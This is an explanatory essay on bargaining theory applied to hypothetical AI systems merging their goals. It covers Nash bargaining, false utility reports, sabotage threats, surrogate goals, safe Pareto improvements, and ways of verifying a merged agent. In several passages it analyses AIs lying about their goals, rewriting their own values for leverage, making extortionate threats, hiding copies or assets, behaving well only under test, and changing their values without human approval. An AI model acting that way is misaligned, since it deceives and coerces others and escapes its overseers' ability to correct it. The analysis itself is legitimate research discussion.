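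Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, still maximize Nash's product of gains, but they treat what groups could achieve alone as limits on the agreement. Each party's gain is still measured from what it could get by itself. If no pair may receive less than it could produce on its own, maximizing the product gives A and B 5.5 each and C 1.

Sometimes no division is stable. If any two of the three AIs could seize the whole 12 from the third, a stable division would have to give each pair at least 12, for a total of 36 across the three pairs. But each AI belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' shares can total only 24. Some pair would therefore always do better by breaking away. A completed merger would end this problem, but the parties might never reach one.

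They also have a reason to merge in stages. If A and B merge first, they can produce 11 without C and 12 with it. Nash's rule then splits the remaining gain of 1 equally between the merged agent and C, so C gets only 0.5. Dai's singleton might form this way, with the last AIs to join getting the worst terms.

The number of parties also affects how the gains are divided, and it is easy to change when the parties are software. If A and B can produce 12 units of value only by working together, Nash's rule and the Shapley value both give each of them 6. If A splits into two agents and all three must consent, both rules give each agent 4, so A's two halves get 8 in total. A rule for mergers should therefore count principals rather than agents.

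All these examples take as given what each group would get without a wider agreement, but in practice that depends on what the other groups do. For two parties with a common currency, the computer scientist Adam Kalai and the economist Ehud Kalai proposed separating cooperation from competition. The parties carry out the joint plan with the highest total payoff and divide it equally. They then adjust the shares by considering a contest in which each tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. The party that would lose transfers half the margin to the winner. If the best plan yields 14 and A would win the contest by 4, each party starts with 7 and B transfers 2 to A, so A gets 9 and B gets 5.

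Harsanyi described a more general solution in 1963, for any number of parties and without a common currency. A single set of weights converts everybody's utilities into one unit. Each possible group plans how it would act in a conflict with everyone outside it, to maximize its own weighted total minus the outsiders' total. Within each group, the members share the gains equally in weighted units, starting from what smaller groups could secure. The final plan must also maximize everybody's weighted sum under the same weights, so the parties can give those weights directly to the merged agent.

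This solution reduces to Nash's when the disagreement point is fixed, and to Kalai and Kalai's when two parties share a currency. With more parties and a shared currency, it becomes a form of the Shapley value. At least one solution exists under some technical conditions, but with more than two parties there may be several. Finding a solution also takes a lot of work, since 20 AIs could form more than a million groups. More seriously, this method gives a larger share to parties that could do more damage in a conflict, which rewards an AI for being dangerous.

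### Products or sums

Nash's rule maximizes a product, while under Harsanyi's theorem the merged agent should maximize a sum. Garrabrant (2022) makes a broader case for products in *Geometric Rationality*. The title refers to techniques that tend to maximize a geometric average, or equivalently the average of a logarithm. These include Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, in which a gambler sizes each bet to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth.

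Garrabrant observes that maximizing the sum of utilities lets somebody with enormous utilities claim nearly all the resources. Maximizing the utility of the worst-off party gives the same advantage to somebody who is almost impossible to please. Both problems depend on how we scale the utilities. Maximizing the product of the parties' gains avoids them, because rescaling a party's utility doesn't change which option has the largest product. If we choose units so that each party gains 1 from that option, it also maximizes both the sum of the gains and the smallest gain.

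However, a product can rank a lottery above each of its outcomes. In Dai's example, one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Pursuing either goal for certain gives a product of 1 × 0 = 0, but choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains that multiplying the parties' expected utilities creates terms that combine one party's utility with the other's, which can make a lottery score higher than any of its outcomes. An agent that maximizes expected utility never has such a preference, so the product must violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Garrabrant accepts this and rejects the independence condition.

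In Garrabrant's example, a couple are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either. The following numbers fit the story, with 0 as the disagreement point for both:

| City | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 |
| Boston | 3 | 4 |
| California | 3 | 20 |

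If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, the products are 4 and 12, so the couple choose Boston. Now suppose they plan to go to California if Bob gets the offer, and need a fallback for the 20% chance that he doesn't. With Atlanta, Alice expects 3.2 and Bob 16.2, for a product of 51.8. With Boston, Alice expects 3 and Bob 16.8, for a product of 50.4, so they now prefer Atlanta. Mixing the same chance of California into both options has reversed their preference, which violates independence.

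The usual objection is that a swindler could exploit the couple by letting them choose Atlanta as their fallback, waiting until the job falls through, and then charging them a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse because they judge the plan as a whole, and Bob has already had his share of it, a good chance of ending up in California.

This may not be a preference at all. Once the job has fallen through, Bob would still rather live in Boston, and something more like a promise to Alice seems to hold him back. If Bob could pay Alice, the couple might also do better by choosing the city with the highest total value and compensating whoever lost out. Garrabrant's example assumes that no efficient payment is possible.

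When AIs merge only once, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the parties can use the product to set the weights before they build an agent that maximizes the weighted sum. The couple's plan is Pareto optimal, so some weighted sum also selects it. The weights are inversely proportional to the expected gains, so gains of 3.2 for Alice and 16.2 for Bob give Alice about five times Bob's weight. With weights of 5 and 1, Atlanta scores 21, Boston 19 and California 35, so an agent that maximized this sum would follow the same plan without violating independence. The product violates independence because it chooses different weights for different sets of options. If the California job had never been possible, for example, it would have selected Boston and weights of 4 and 3.

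A and B could therefore use a product to choose their bargain and a weighted sum to carry it out. If the bargain includes a lottery, they would hold the draw before carrying it out. The order matters because an agent that recalculated the product after the job fell through would move the couple to Boston, and Alice would lose the concession she got in return for Bob's chance of California.

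## False reports and threats

An AI can tamper with everything a bargaining rule depends on. It can lie about its utilities, and it can shift the disagreement point by arranging for the other side to suffer if talks fail. Nash's assumption that bargainers fully know each other's preferences rules out the lies but not this kind of threat.

### Lying about a goal

If A and B are honest, Nash's rule picks Q, which is worth 8 to A and 6 to B. If B instead reports that Q is worth only 3 to it, Q looks like a bigger sacrifice for B than it is, and the rule picks a lottery with about a 71% chance of Q and a 29% chance of R. B's true expected utility rises from 6 to about 7.14, and A's falls from 8 to about 5.71.

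As the value B reports for Q falls towards 2, B's true utility rises to almost 7.5. If B reports less than 2, a lottery between P and R appears better for both parties than Q, so the rule picks a fair coin toss between P and R, which is worth only 5 to B. A can lie too. If B is honest, A can raise its own utility from 8 to about 8.18 by reporting that Q is worth 4.5 to it. But if A reports 4.5 and B reports 3, the rule again picks the coin toss, and each gets 5, which is less than they would have got if both had told the truth.

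Lying in a merger also has a drawback that an ordinary negotiator doesn't face, because the merged agent will pursue the goal that B reported. Suppose the agent later discovers a plan worth 8 to A and 4 to B. It will choose this plan over Q, which it believes is worth only 3 to B, although B would rather have Q. B's lie may do B more harm as the agent faces more decisions that nobody foresaw.

### Two impossibility theorems

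A different rule might seem to solve the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 showed how little room there is for one. Their theorem concerns rules that take each party's ranking of the options and pick one option without using chance. Suppose that such a rule meets three conditions:

- There are at least three options that the rule could pick.
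- The parties may rank the options in any order.
- No party can ever get an option it prefers by reporting a false ranking, whatever the others report.

The rule must then be a dictatorship, which always picks the same party's favourite.

Choosing at random helps only a little. Gibbard proved in 1977 that if a rule gives nobody a reason to lie, and never gives any chance to an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative, it must pick a dictator by lot. Aanund Hylland extended this result to rules that use full utility functions. For A and B, such a rule draws lots between P and R. With equal chances, each gets 5 on average, whereas Q, the compromise that made merging attractive, would give them 8 and 6.

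The second condition offers a way to remove the incentive to lie when the parties know something about each other's preferences in advance. Suppose three parties must agree on a tariff, and each dislikes a tariff more the further it is from its own ideal. If they choose the middle of the three ideals, none of them can gain by lying. The goals of AIs that are merging everything they own are unlikely to be so simple.

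Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite proved a second theorem in 1983, about a seller who owns one indivisible thing and a buyer who may want it. Each knows only its own valuation. The two valuations are independent, and each could lie anywhere in a known range. If the ranges overlap, no procedure can guarantee all of the following:

- The thing changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
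- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- Honesty is each party's best policy if the other is honest.
- Nobody outside the deal puts money in.

This theorem uses a weaker condition for honesty than Gibbard and Satterthwaite's, since telling the truth has to be a party's best choice only when the other party is truthful too. But it also assumes that the parties can refuse to take part, as AIs can before they merge. If both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the best procedure completes a sale only when the buyer values the item at least 25 more than the seller does, so it loses about 16% of the possible gains.

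Two AIs face a similar problem if each knows only its own benefit from merging and either can walk away. Some mergers that would help both won't happen, because each holds out for better terms. The theorem does not rule out deals that everyone knows are worthwhile. If the buyer's valuation is certainly above 60 and the seller's is certainly below 40, a fixed price of 50 works. Likewise, if A and B both know that the alternative to merging is a ruinous war, they could accept fixed terms that leave both better off, whatever their exact goals.

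### Inspection and altered values

Both theorems assume that a party's preferences are private. This assumption may not hold for AIs that can read each other's code. If B could determine A's utilities this way, A could no longer misreport them. However, the parameters of a neural network do not list its utilities, so working out a goal from them is hard.

Inspection can also reveal too much. Suppose A has a secret weapon. It could demand a larger share because of it, but if A proves that the weapon exists, B can prepare a defence. They could use a sealed program to examine the evidence and report only how much the weapon is worth, with B promising in advance to accept the result. Both would have to trust that program with their secrets, which is a large part of the trust that a merger requires.

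Even a perfect inspection shows only what an AI wants at the time. B could rewrite itself so that Q really is worth 3 to it. A's inspectors would confirm the number, and B would get an outcome worth 7.14 by its original values, the same as it got by lying. In the fuel example, A could rewrite itself to value fuel in proportion to its amount, which would raise its share under Nash's rule from half to two thirds. By A's old values, the larger share is worth 8.16 instead of 7.07. If B did the same, the split would return to half each.

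A state could get the same advantage by training its AI to drive a hard bargain. The other side could insist on using the goals the AIs had at an earlier date, but that requires records nobody can forge. Altering the AI also has the same drawback as lying, since the merged agent will serve the AI's new goal.

Changing an agent's values can sometimes help the other side too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If both come to care about not exploiting each other, they may cooperate, and each ends up better off even by its old values. Amartya Sen discussed this possibility in 1974, and some proposed defences against threats also rely on deliberately changing values.

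### Threats that nobody carries out

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to cases where the parties can threaten each other. Each party first declares what it will do if talks fail, and is bound by that declaration. The declarations determine the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from there as before.

Suppose A and B are dividing their fuel, and each can also threaten to sabotage the other. Sabotage costs the saboteur 1. A's sabotage would cost B 5, while B's would cost A only 2. Nash's rule then gives these results:

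| Who threatens | Disagreement point | A's share of fuel | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 50% | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| A only | (−1, −5) | 62% | 7.85 | 6.20 |
| B only | (−2, −1) | 47% | 6.84 | 7.29 |
| Both | (−3, −6) | 58% | 7.62 | 6.48 |

Each AI does better by making the threat, whatever the other does. Both threaten, and they reach an agreement without sabotaging anything. But A's weight in the merged goal is now 0.54 instead of 0.50, and the merged agent will give A 58% of the fuel.

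Threats can matter even when two parties seem equally strong. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes a game in which the set of possible results is symmetrical and each player can guarantee itself a payoff of 0. The two players can get at most 3 in total, and one of them has a move that leaves it exactly 1 ahead of the other, whatever the other does. With threats taken into account, that player gets 2 and the other gets 1, instead of an equal split.

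Kohlberg and Neyman extend the theory to any number of players and use it to calculate how much the power to block production is worth. If a large population can produce nothing without one regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth about 25% of the total output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42%, but if either one's approval is enough, they are together worth only 8.5%. A single regulator's position is worth only about 6% if refusing approval for no good reason brings an expected penalty equal to half the lost output. A group of AIs planning a merger could therefore protect itself by ensuring that no single member controls anything essential.

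The model depends on the parties keeping their word. Once talks have failed, A would lose 1 by sabotaging B and gain nothing, so B might not take the threat seriously. People who make threats often face this problem. An AI may be able to solve it by handing the decision to a program that carries out the sabotage automatically. AIs that can commit firmly enough to merge can probably also commit to threats.

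### Extortion and bargaining positions

A and B could try to agree to ignore threats, but they would then need to distinguish a threat from an ordinary bargaining position. In an earlier example, B got better terms because its state had a smaller project it could carry out alone. B would pursue that project for its own sake if talks failed. A's sabotage is different because A would have no interest in it unless it could influence B.

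Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill use another test to tell threats from ordinary trades in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). In their example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved, whereas an ordinary trade wouldn't leave him worse off.

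Both tests can fail. Suppose A's state takes water from a river to irrigate its farms, leaving too little for B's state downstream, and asks for payment to stop. B's state is worse off than if A's had never existed, yet A's state wants the water for ordinary reasons. Asking what A would do if it couldn't influence B gives a better answer here, but an AI that can alter its values can defeat this test too. If A gives itself a strong enough desire to sabotage B, it can truthfully report that it would do so anyway. A also gains from being able to make threats, so it has a reason to reject any rule that ignores them.

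Moorhouse and MacAskill consider trade and compromise between people with different values a major reason for optimism about the long-term future, but they think threats could cancel the gains. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good things or take fewer resources to produce. If so, carrying out threats could do enough harm to outweigh most of the good in the future, even if it used only a small share of all resources. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system to prevent such threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone.

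They admit they haven't studied threats closely, and they don't estimate how likely anyone is to carry them out. The argument is strongest for a world in which many independent parties keep bargaining. A completed merger would end threats between its members, because no separate parties would remain to make them. But those threats would already have influenced the weights the members set, and outsiders could still threaten the merged agent.

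### Committing first

A threat or demand works best if the other side learns of it before making its own. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on preventing conflict between AIs, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before either finds out, and then neither successor can back down.

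One solution is for each AI to demand 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an AI that is known to back down invites high demands, so each may prefer a commitment that it can't revoke. Each then has an incentive to commit quickly, before learning much about the other side. This is a reason to doubt that more capable AIs will always bargain well, since greater skill doesn't help an AI that can no longer change its demand.

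A policy of ignoring threats is a commitment of this kind. If A knows that B will never give in to sabotage, A has nothing to gain by threatening it. But B has to convince A before A commits itself. If A is already committed to the sabotage and B refuses, A loses 1 and B loses 5. B also needs to tell threats apart from hard bargaining, or it could reject good deals.

### Surrogate goals

A principal can also give its AI a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal added so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the principal cares about. This makes failed threats less harmful without stopping anyone from making threats. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year.

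*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob can instruct his AI to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and she is as likely to get her way as before. If she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing. By contrast, a policy of never giving in would leave Alice worse off, so she would have more reason to resist it.

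If Bob's AI cares equally about both threats, Alice has no reason to switch to the harmless one, so Bob could make the AI a little more willing to give in to it. Alice also has to believe that the AI will treat burnt money like an attack on the business. Even with surrogate goals, the extorter still gains from extortion. In the fuel example, A would still get its 58%, though B would be safe from real sabotage if talks broke down.

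Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt such a goal. They built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the other version, the company threatens to burn its own money. They measured whether a model gave in to the money-burning threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

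Simply instructing the model to adopt the goal worked poorly. A three-step method did much better. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote it with the ordinary threat, and then responded to the rewritten version in a new conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals. Further training on examples worked about as well, but had more side effects. In 1,216 other situations where the model could prevent money from being burned, the trained model's choices shifted by about 9%, compared with 1% to 5% under the three-step method.

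The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old. The researchers had to write their instructions carefully, because some models refused to give in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless ones. The experiment shows that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike when it has only two possible answers. No opponent chose which threat to make, so the experiment doesn't show that real threateners would switch.

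### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one case of a more general idea. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. Each commission will send an army, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both commissions demand the desert, the countries go to war.

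The parliaments can instead tell their commissions to send only a leader, and to treat a clash between leaders as though it were as bad as war. The table shows the true value of each result to Aliceland and Bobbesia:

| Aliceland | Bobbesia | With armies | With leaders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | Demands | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Demands | Refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Refrains | Demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
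| Refrains | Refrains | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choices and incentives as before, so they should make the same demands. The only difference is that nobody dies when both demand the desert. The parliaments don't have to predict how often this will happen. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the instructions that is certain to leave every party at least as well off, however the representatives would have played. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, each country's expected utility rises from 0.75 to 1.

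The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each parliament's instructions must also depend on the other's. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed leader. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that rely on promises, where the parties can check afterwards whether the promises were kept.

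Some games have no safe Pareto improvement. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for ways to create more. In their method, the representatives choose between labels, and the parties agree in advance which real actions each combination of labels leads to. The parties can also agree to pay each other. In tests on 50,000 random games at each of seven sizes, payments greatly increased how often an improvement existed and how much it was worth.

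They also propose selling the risk of conflict to an outsider. Two drivers are playing Chicken. A crash gives each a utility of -9, and any other result gives them a total of 6. They agree never to crash, but if both choose the label for driving on, they pay the outsider a total of 24, which leaves each as badly off as a crash would. If the outsider expects each driver to choose that label one time in six, the contract is worth 2/3 to the outsider. Selling it at this price raises the drivers' total expected utility from about 5.33 to 6. However, the outsider must have no influence on the game, and two AIs bargaining over most of the world's resources might struggle to find such an outsider.

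There are often several safe improvements, and the parties may disagree about which to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tend to make this disagreement worse, since they let one party gain at the other's expense. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party could accept whichever improvement the other prefers, because the accepting party will usually still gain something.

A more serious problem is that making conflict less destructive may encourage the parties to demand more. If the parliaments know in advance that a clash will be harmless, they may choose more aggressive commissions. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an AI should make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies improvements for parties that do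 form expectations about each other. In one version, each AI keeps its original demand but offers a less destructive fallback, which applies if the demands clash and the other AI has made the same kind of offer. For example, they could still fight for control, but without using the doomsday device. The paper identifies conditions under which each party would choose to do this. One is that each can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments, which requires knowing more about an AI than its current plan.

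Early decisions could also make these improvements impossible. The Center gives the example of developers forbidding their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed all humans, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks it would add little risk. But the AI would have to judge for itself whether the exception applied, and an AI with bad values could use it as an excuse to change its values in other ways.

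## Building and verifying a merged agent

Once A and B have settled on a goal, they have to turn the agreement into a working agent. They can build a joint successor or rewrite their own goals, both of which Wei Dai proposed.

### Building a joint successor

Building a successor takes four steps:

1. A and B write a design, which covers the goal, the beliefs the agent starts with and the method it uses to choose actions.
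2. Each AI checks that an agent with this design would pursue the agreed goal.
3. They build the agent together, and each checks that the finished machine matches the design.
4. Each transfers its resources to the new agent.

A and B can do all the checking themselves. Building the machine together helps with the third step, because watching a new machine being built is easier than finding out what code an existing one is running. The forum post *How could AIs see each other's source code?* describes finding this out as a hard, unsolved empirical problem. An inspector might attach a debugger to the processor, copy the contents of its memory, work out the program from the copy and then prove something about it. A and B can avoid most of this work if they assemble the new machine from parts that both have examined. But watching the construction doesn't help with the second step, since a machine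 can match its design perfectly and still have the wrong goal.

The fourth step is risky for whoever goes first. Suppose A and B each own half the fuel, and a fraction *x* of the total is again worth 10√*x* to its user. A transfers its half to a successor that gives both goals equal weight. B claims to have lost its half, but secretly keeps it. The successor divides A's fuel evenly between the two goals, so A's goal gets a quarter of the total, worth 5, while B's goal gets three quarters, including the half B kept, worth 8.66. Without the merger, each would have had 7.07.

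Dai later suggested a remedy in which A and B program the successor to pursue the joint goal only once it has received both agents' resources. If only one agent transfers its resources, the successor uses them exactly as that agent would have, so A loses nothing by going first.

One drawback of this protection is that the successor must contain A's original goal and A's way of pursuing it, and B can read both while checking the design. If B then withdraws, it keeps what it has learned. The successor also has to know what B owns, or B can transfer part of its fuel and hide the rest. The AIs could limit the damage by transferring everything in small instalments, each waiting for the other before sending more. But some assets, such as a legal privilege or an obligation to a third party, can't be divided this way.

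### Rewriting both AIs

If the AIs rewrite themselves instead, each has more to verify about the other. A must check that B has adopted the agreed goal, that the rewritten B controls everything the old B controlled, and that no copy of the old B survives. A surviving copy matters less after a transfer to a successor, because the successor already holds B's assets. After a rewrite, the assets stay with B, and a hidden copy of the old B might recover them.

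Going first is also more dangerous, because A gives up its reasons to resist. For example, A might rewrite itself to give both original goals a weight of 1/2, and B might then break its promise and keep its old goal.

| Plan | Worth to A before the rewrite | Worth to A after it | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Q | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| R | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The two still have to agree on a plan, and each still gets 0 if they don't. Before the rewrite, Nash's rule picked Q. Now the product of their utilities is 42 for Q and 50 for R, and no lottery gives a higher product than R, so the rule picks R. This is B's favourite plan, and it does nothing for A's original goal. A can see that B cheated, but it now cares about B's goal and would rather have R than no deal.

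A could protect itself by adopting a conditional goal. It would pursue the joint goal if B has rewritten itself too, and its old goal otherwise. A could then safely rewrite itself first, provided it can tell whether B has really changed.

### The last two blocs

Dai suggested that a trusted third party could verify these rewrites. The inspector could examine both AIs and certify the result without revealing either one's secrets to the other. While many AIs remain separate, A and B may find a suitable inspector among them. But if the inspector is another AI, C, it might prefer to report a problem if a merger of A and B would leave it with worse terms later.

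If merging continues, two blocs will eventually remain, and everyone with much power will belong to one of them. Dai asked who would then act as the trusted third party. Anyone outside both blocs would be weak enough to bribe or capture, so merging might stall before the two blocs combine.

In later discussions, Dai described how two AIs could verify each other without an outside inspector. Each AI rebuilds itself from scratch while the other watches, so both know what the new versions are running. They could build one joint machine the same way, which Dai called "secure joint construction". Two blocs that can do this could also build the neutral inspector they lack. This solves the puzzle only if the blocs can predict how a machine will behave from its design. Otherwise, an inspector they build together would be no easier to trust than a successor.

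### Programs that read each other

Reliable inspection could be valuable even without a merger. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Selfish players who meet only once will both defect.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game by having each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can do better by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*,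 trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.

Tennenholtz also proved that, for any number of players, if a combination of strategies gives each player at least as much as the others could hold it down to, some program equilibrium produces that combination. Every player submits the same program, which plays its part in the agreed combination if all the programs match and punishes any player whose program differs. If a plan goes ahead only when A and B both choose it, each can hold the other to 0, so there are program equilibria for P, for Q and for R. Reading each other's programs lets the AIs enforce a bargain, but they still have to choose which bargain to enforce. Dai conjectured that AIs could achieve by merging any cooperation they could achieve by knowing each other's code, and vice versa.

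Requiring an exact match makes cooperation fragile, because two players with the same intentions would defect if one program contained an extra space. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that doesn't require a match. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but at every step there is a 5% chance that the program cooperates without simulating. The simulations then end, and both programs cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time.

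Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that try to prove things about each other. One of them, DUPOC, defects unless it finds a proof, of at most *k* characters, that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as its proofs are sound, no opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other first. Let S be the statement that they cooperate. If there is a short enough proof of S, both copies will find it and cooperate, so S will be true. The copies' logic can prove this conditional. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. A proof of S therefore exists, and both copies find it.

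CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same reasoning, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though the rule looks friendlier. CUPOD's behaviour also depends on its limit on proof length. Against a program that always defects, it finds the proof and defects if the limit is a billion characters, but cooperates if the limit is 10, because no proof is that short. These programs are only a few lines long, yet their behaviour surprises even people who can read all the code.

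### From short programs to neural networks

Language models can already read simple strategies fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name. Programs that used chance were harder to predict.

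Newer models would probably do better, but the programs came from a public library and nobody had written them to fool an inspector. In a second experiment, the researchers had models write programs for repeated games where each player could see the other's previous program. Only players told to deceive where it helped used feints. They didn't score much better than their opponents, which is mildly encouraging, but a merger needs a higher standard because an AI that misjudges its successor can't try again.

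Proofs about programs like DUPOC work because the program's text contains its whole decision rule. The code that runs a neural network is also fairly short, but it mostly multiplies the input by large tables of numbers, called parameters. Two networks with opposite goals can run the same code and differ only in their parameters. Training sets the parameters, which can number in the hundreds of billions, and no goal is written out among them.

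To prove that a network will maximize an agreed sum of utilities, A and B would need to define mathematically what that means for every input the network might receive. They would also need a model of how its outputs affect the world, and the proof would have to cover all the parameters together. Machine-checked proofs can cover the ordinary software around a network, such as the program that controls its access to resources, but they don't establish how the network would use that access.

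In late 2026, nobody can prove what goal a large network pursues. Developers test its behaviour, read the reasoning it writes down and study its internal activity. These methods can uncover a bad goal but can't rule one out. A network that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, and a model's goals may not be stable enough for one test to predict the next. A and B could run copies of each other in simulated situations, but they would face the same problem. More capable AIs may build better inspection tools, though the networks they inspect may also be better at hiding things.

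This weakens Dai's claim that a new AI is much easier to verify than an existing one. If A and B train a successor together, they can agree on the data and rewards, and each can repeat parts of the training to confirm that the other didn't interfere. They would then know how the successor was trained, but not necessarily what goal it learned, because training rewards behaviour in particular situations and several goals can produce the same behaviour there. The successor might pursue a different goal once it controls both states' resources, a situation it never met in training.

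For limited deals, the AIs can avoid the problem by writing a short program and giving it control of the relevant assets, much as the models in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games submitted programs to act for them. Each side then needs to understand only the program, not the network that wrote it. This could work for a payment that depends on a delivery. But a merged agent has to judge situations nobody foresaw, which no short program can do.

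### AIs without explicit utility functions

In 2019, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that an AI's utility function may be encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. Ngo also thought AIs might find it harder than people to keep agreements. Authorities can physically find a person who cheats, but a program that can copy itself anywhere may escape punishment. AIs may also differ from one another more than people do, and so find each other harder to predict.

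Dai replied that the AIs didn't need to write down their utility functions. They could isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, then build an agent that maximizes a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. If an AI's evaluations were too entangled with the rest of its network to separate, Dai expected it to lose out to AIs that were nearly as intelligent and could merge.

Even if the AIs can extract these parts, they still have to set the weights, and Dai conceded that they would probably have to look inside the networks to do so. A's evaluator may also be accurate for familiar outcomes but badly wrong for strange ones. A merged agent that searches widely for a high total could then choose an outcome that A's evaluator overrates. Dai's point about competition also assumes that separable AIs are nearly as capable as the others, which nobody has shown.

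Dai also suggested that the AIs could negotiate a successor without a formula. A and B might propose candidates, watch how each behaves in a range of cases and keep revising until both accept one. Dai compared this to two people having and raising a child, though parents usually hand over their resources as late as possible and AIs would do so as soon as they could. However, A and B would know only how a candidate behaves in the cases they tried.

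### Mixing rewards and averaging models

Developers already have two ways to make one model serve several goals. The first is to train it on a weighted sum of rewards. A reward model, which is a separate network that scores answers, can represent each goal. With two reward models *R*₁ and *R*₂, the developer chooses a number *μ* between 0 and 1 and trains the model to maximize

(1 − *μ*)*R*₁ + *μR*₂

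This is close to Dai's idea of combining evaluators. The sum has the form given in Harsanyi's theorem. A different compromise requires another round of training.

The second technique is cheaper. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one copy of a model on each reward and then averaged the copies' parameters. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of parameters, the combined model uses

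(1 − *λ*)θ₁ + *λ*θ₂

Changing *λ* produces a range of compromises without further training. In one test, the researchers trained LLaMA-7b, a small language model, to summarize news, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They measured how far the available compromises fell short of an ideal point, so lower scores are better. Averaging parameters scored 0.367, worse than the 0.340 from separate training on several mixtures of the two rewards. On summaries of Reddit posts, averaging did slightly better than separate training, scoring 1.176 against 1.186.

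The copies must start from the same pre-trained model. Rame and colleagues explain that this keeps their parameters close enough to average, and note that the method doesn't work for networks trained from scratch. *λ* is a proportion of parameters, and it may not equal the weight each goal gets in the combined model's behaviour. One can set *λ* to the desired weight and accept that the behaviour may not match, or try several values and keep the one that scores highest.

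Averaging proved less dependable in later work than in the first experiments. In an experiment from *LEMUR* (2026), two simulated teachers each trained a controller for a running robot. One teacher weighted two objectives 0.6 and 0.4, and the other reversed the weights. Although the controllers began with identical parameters and the teachers' preferences were fairly similar, averaging the trained controllers didn't produce an adequate compromise.

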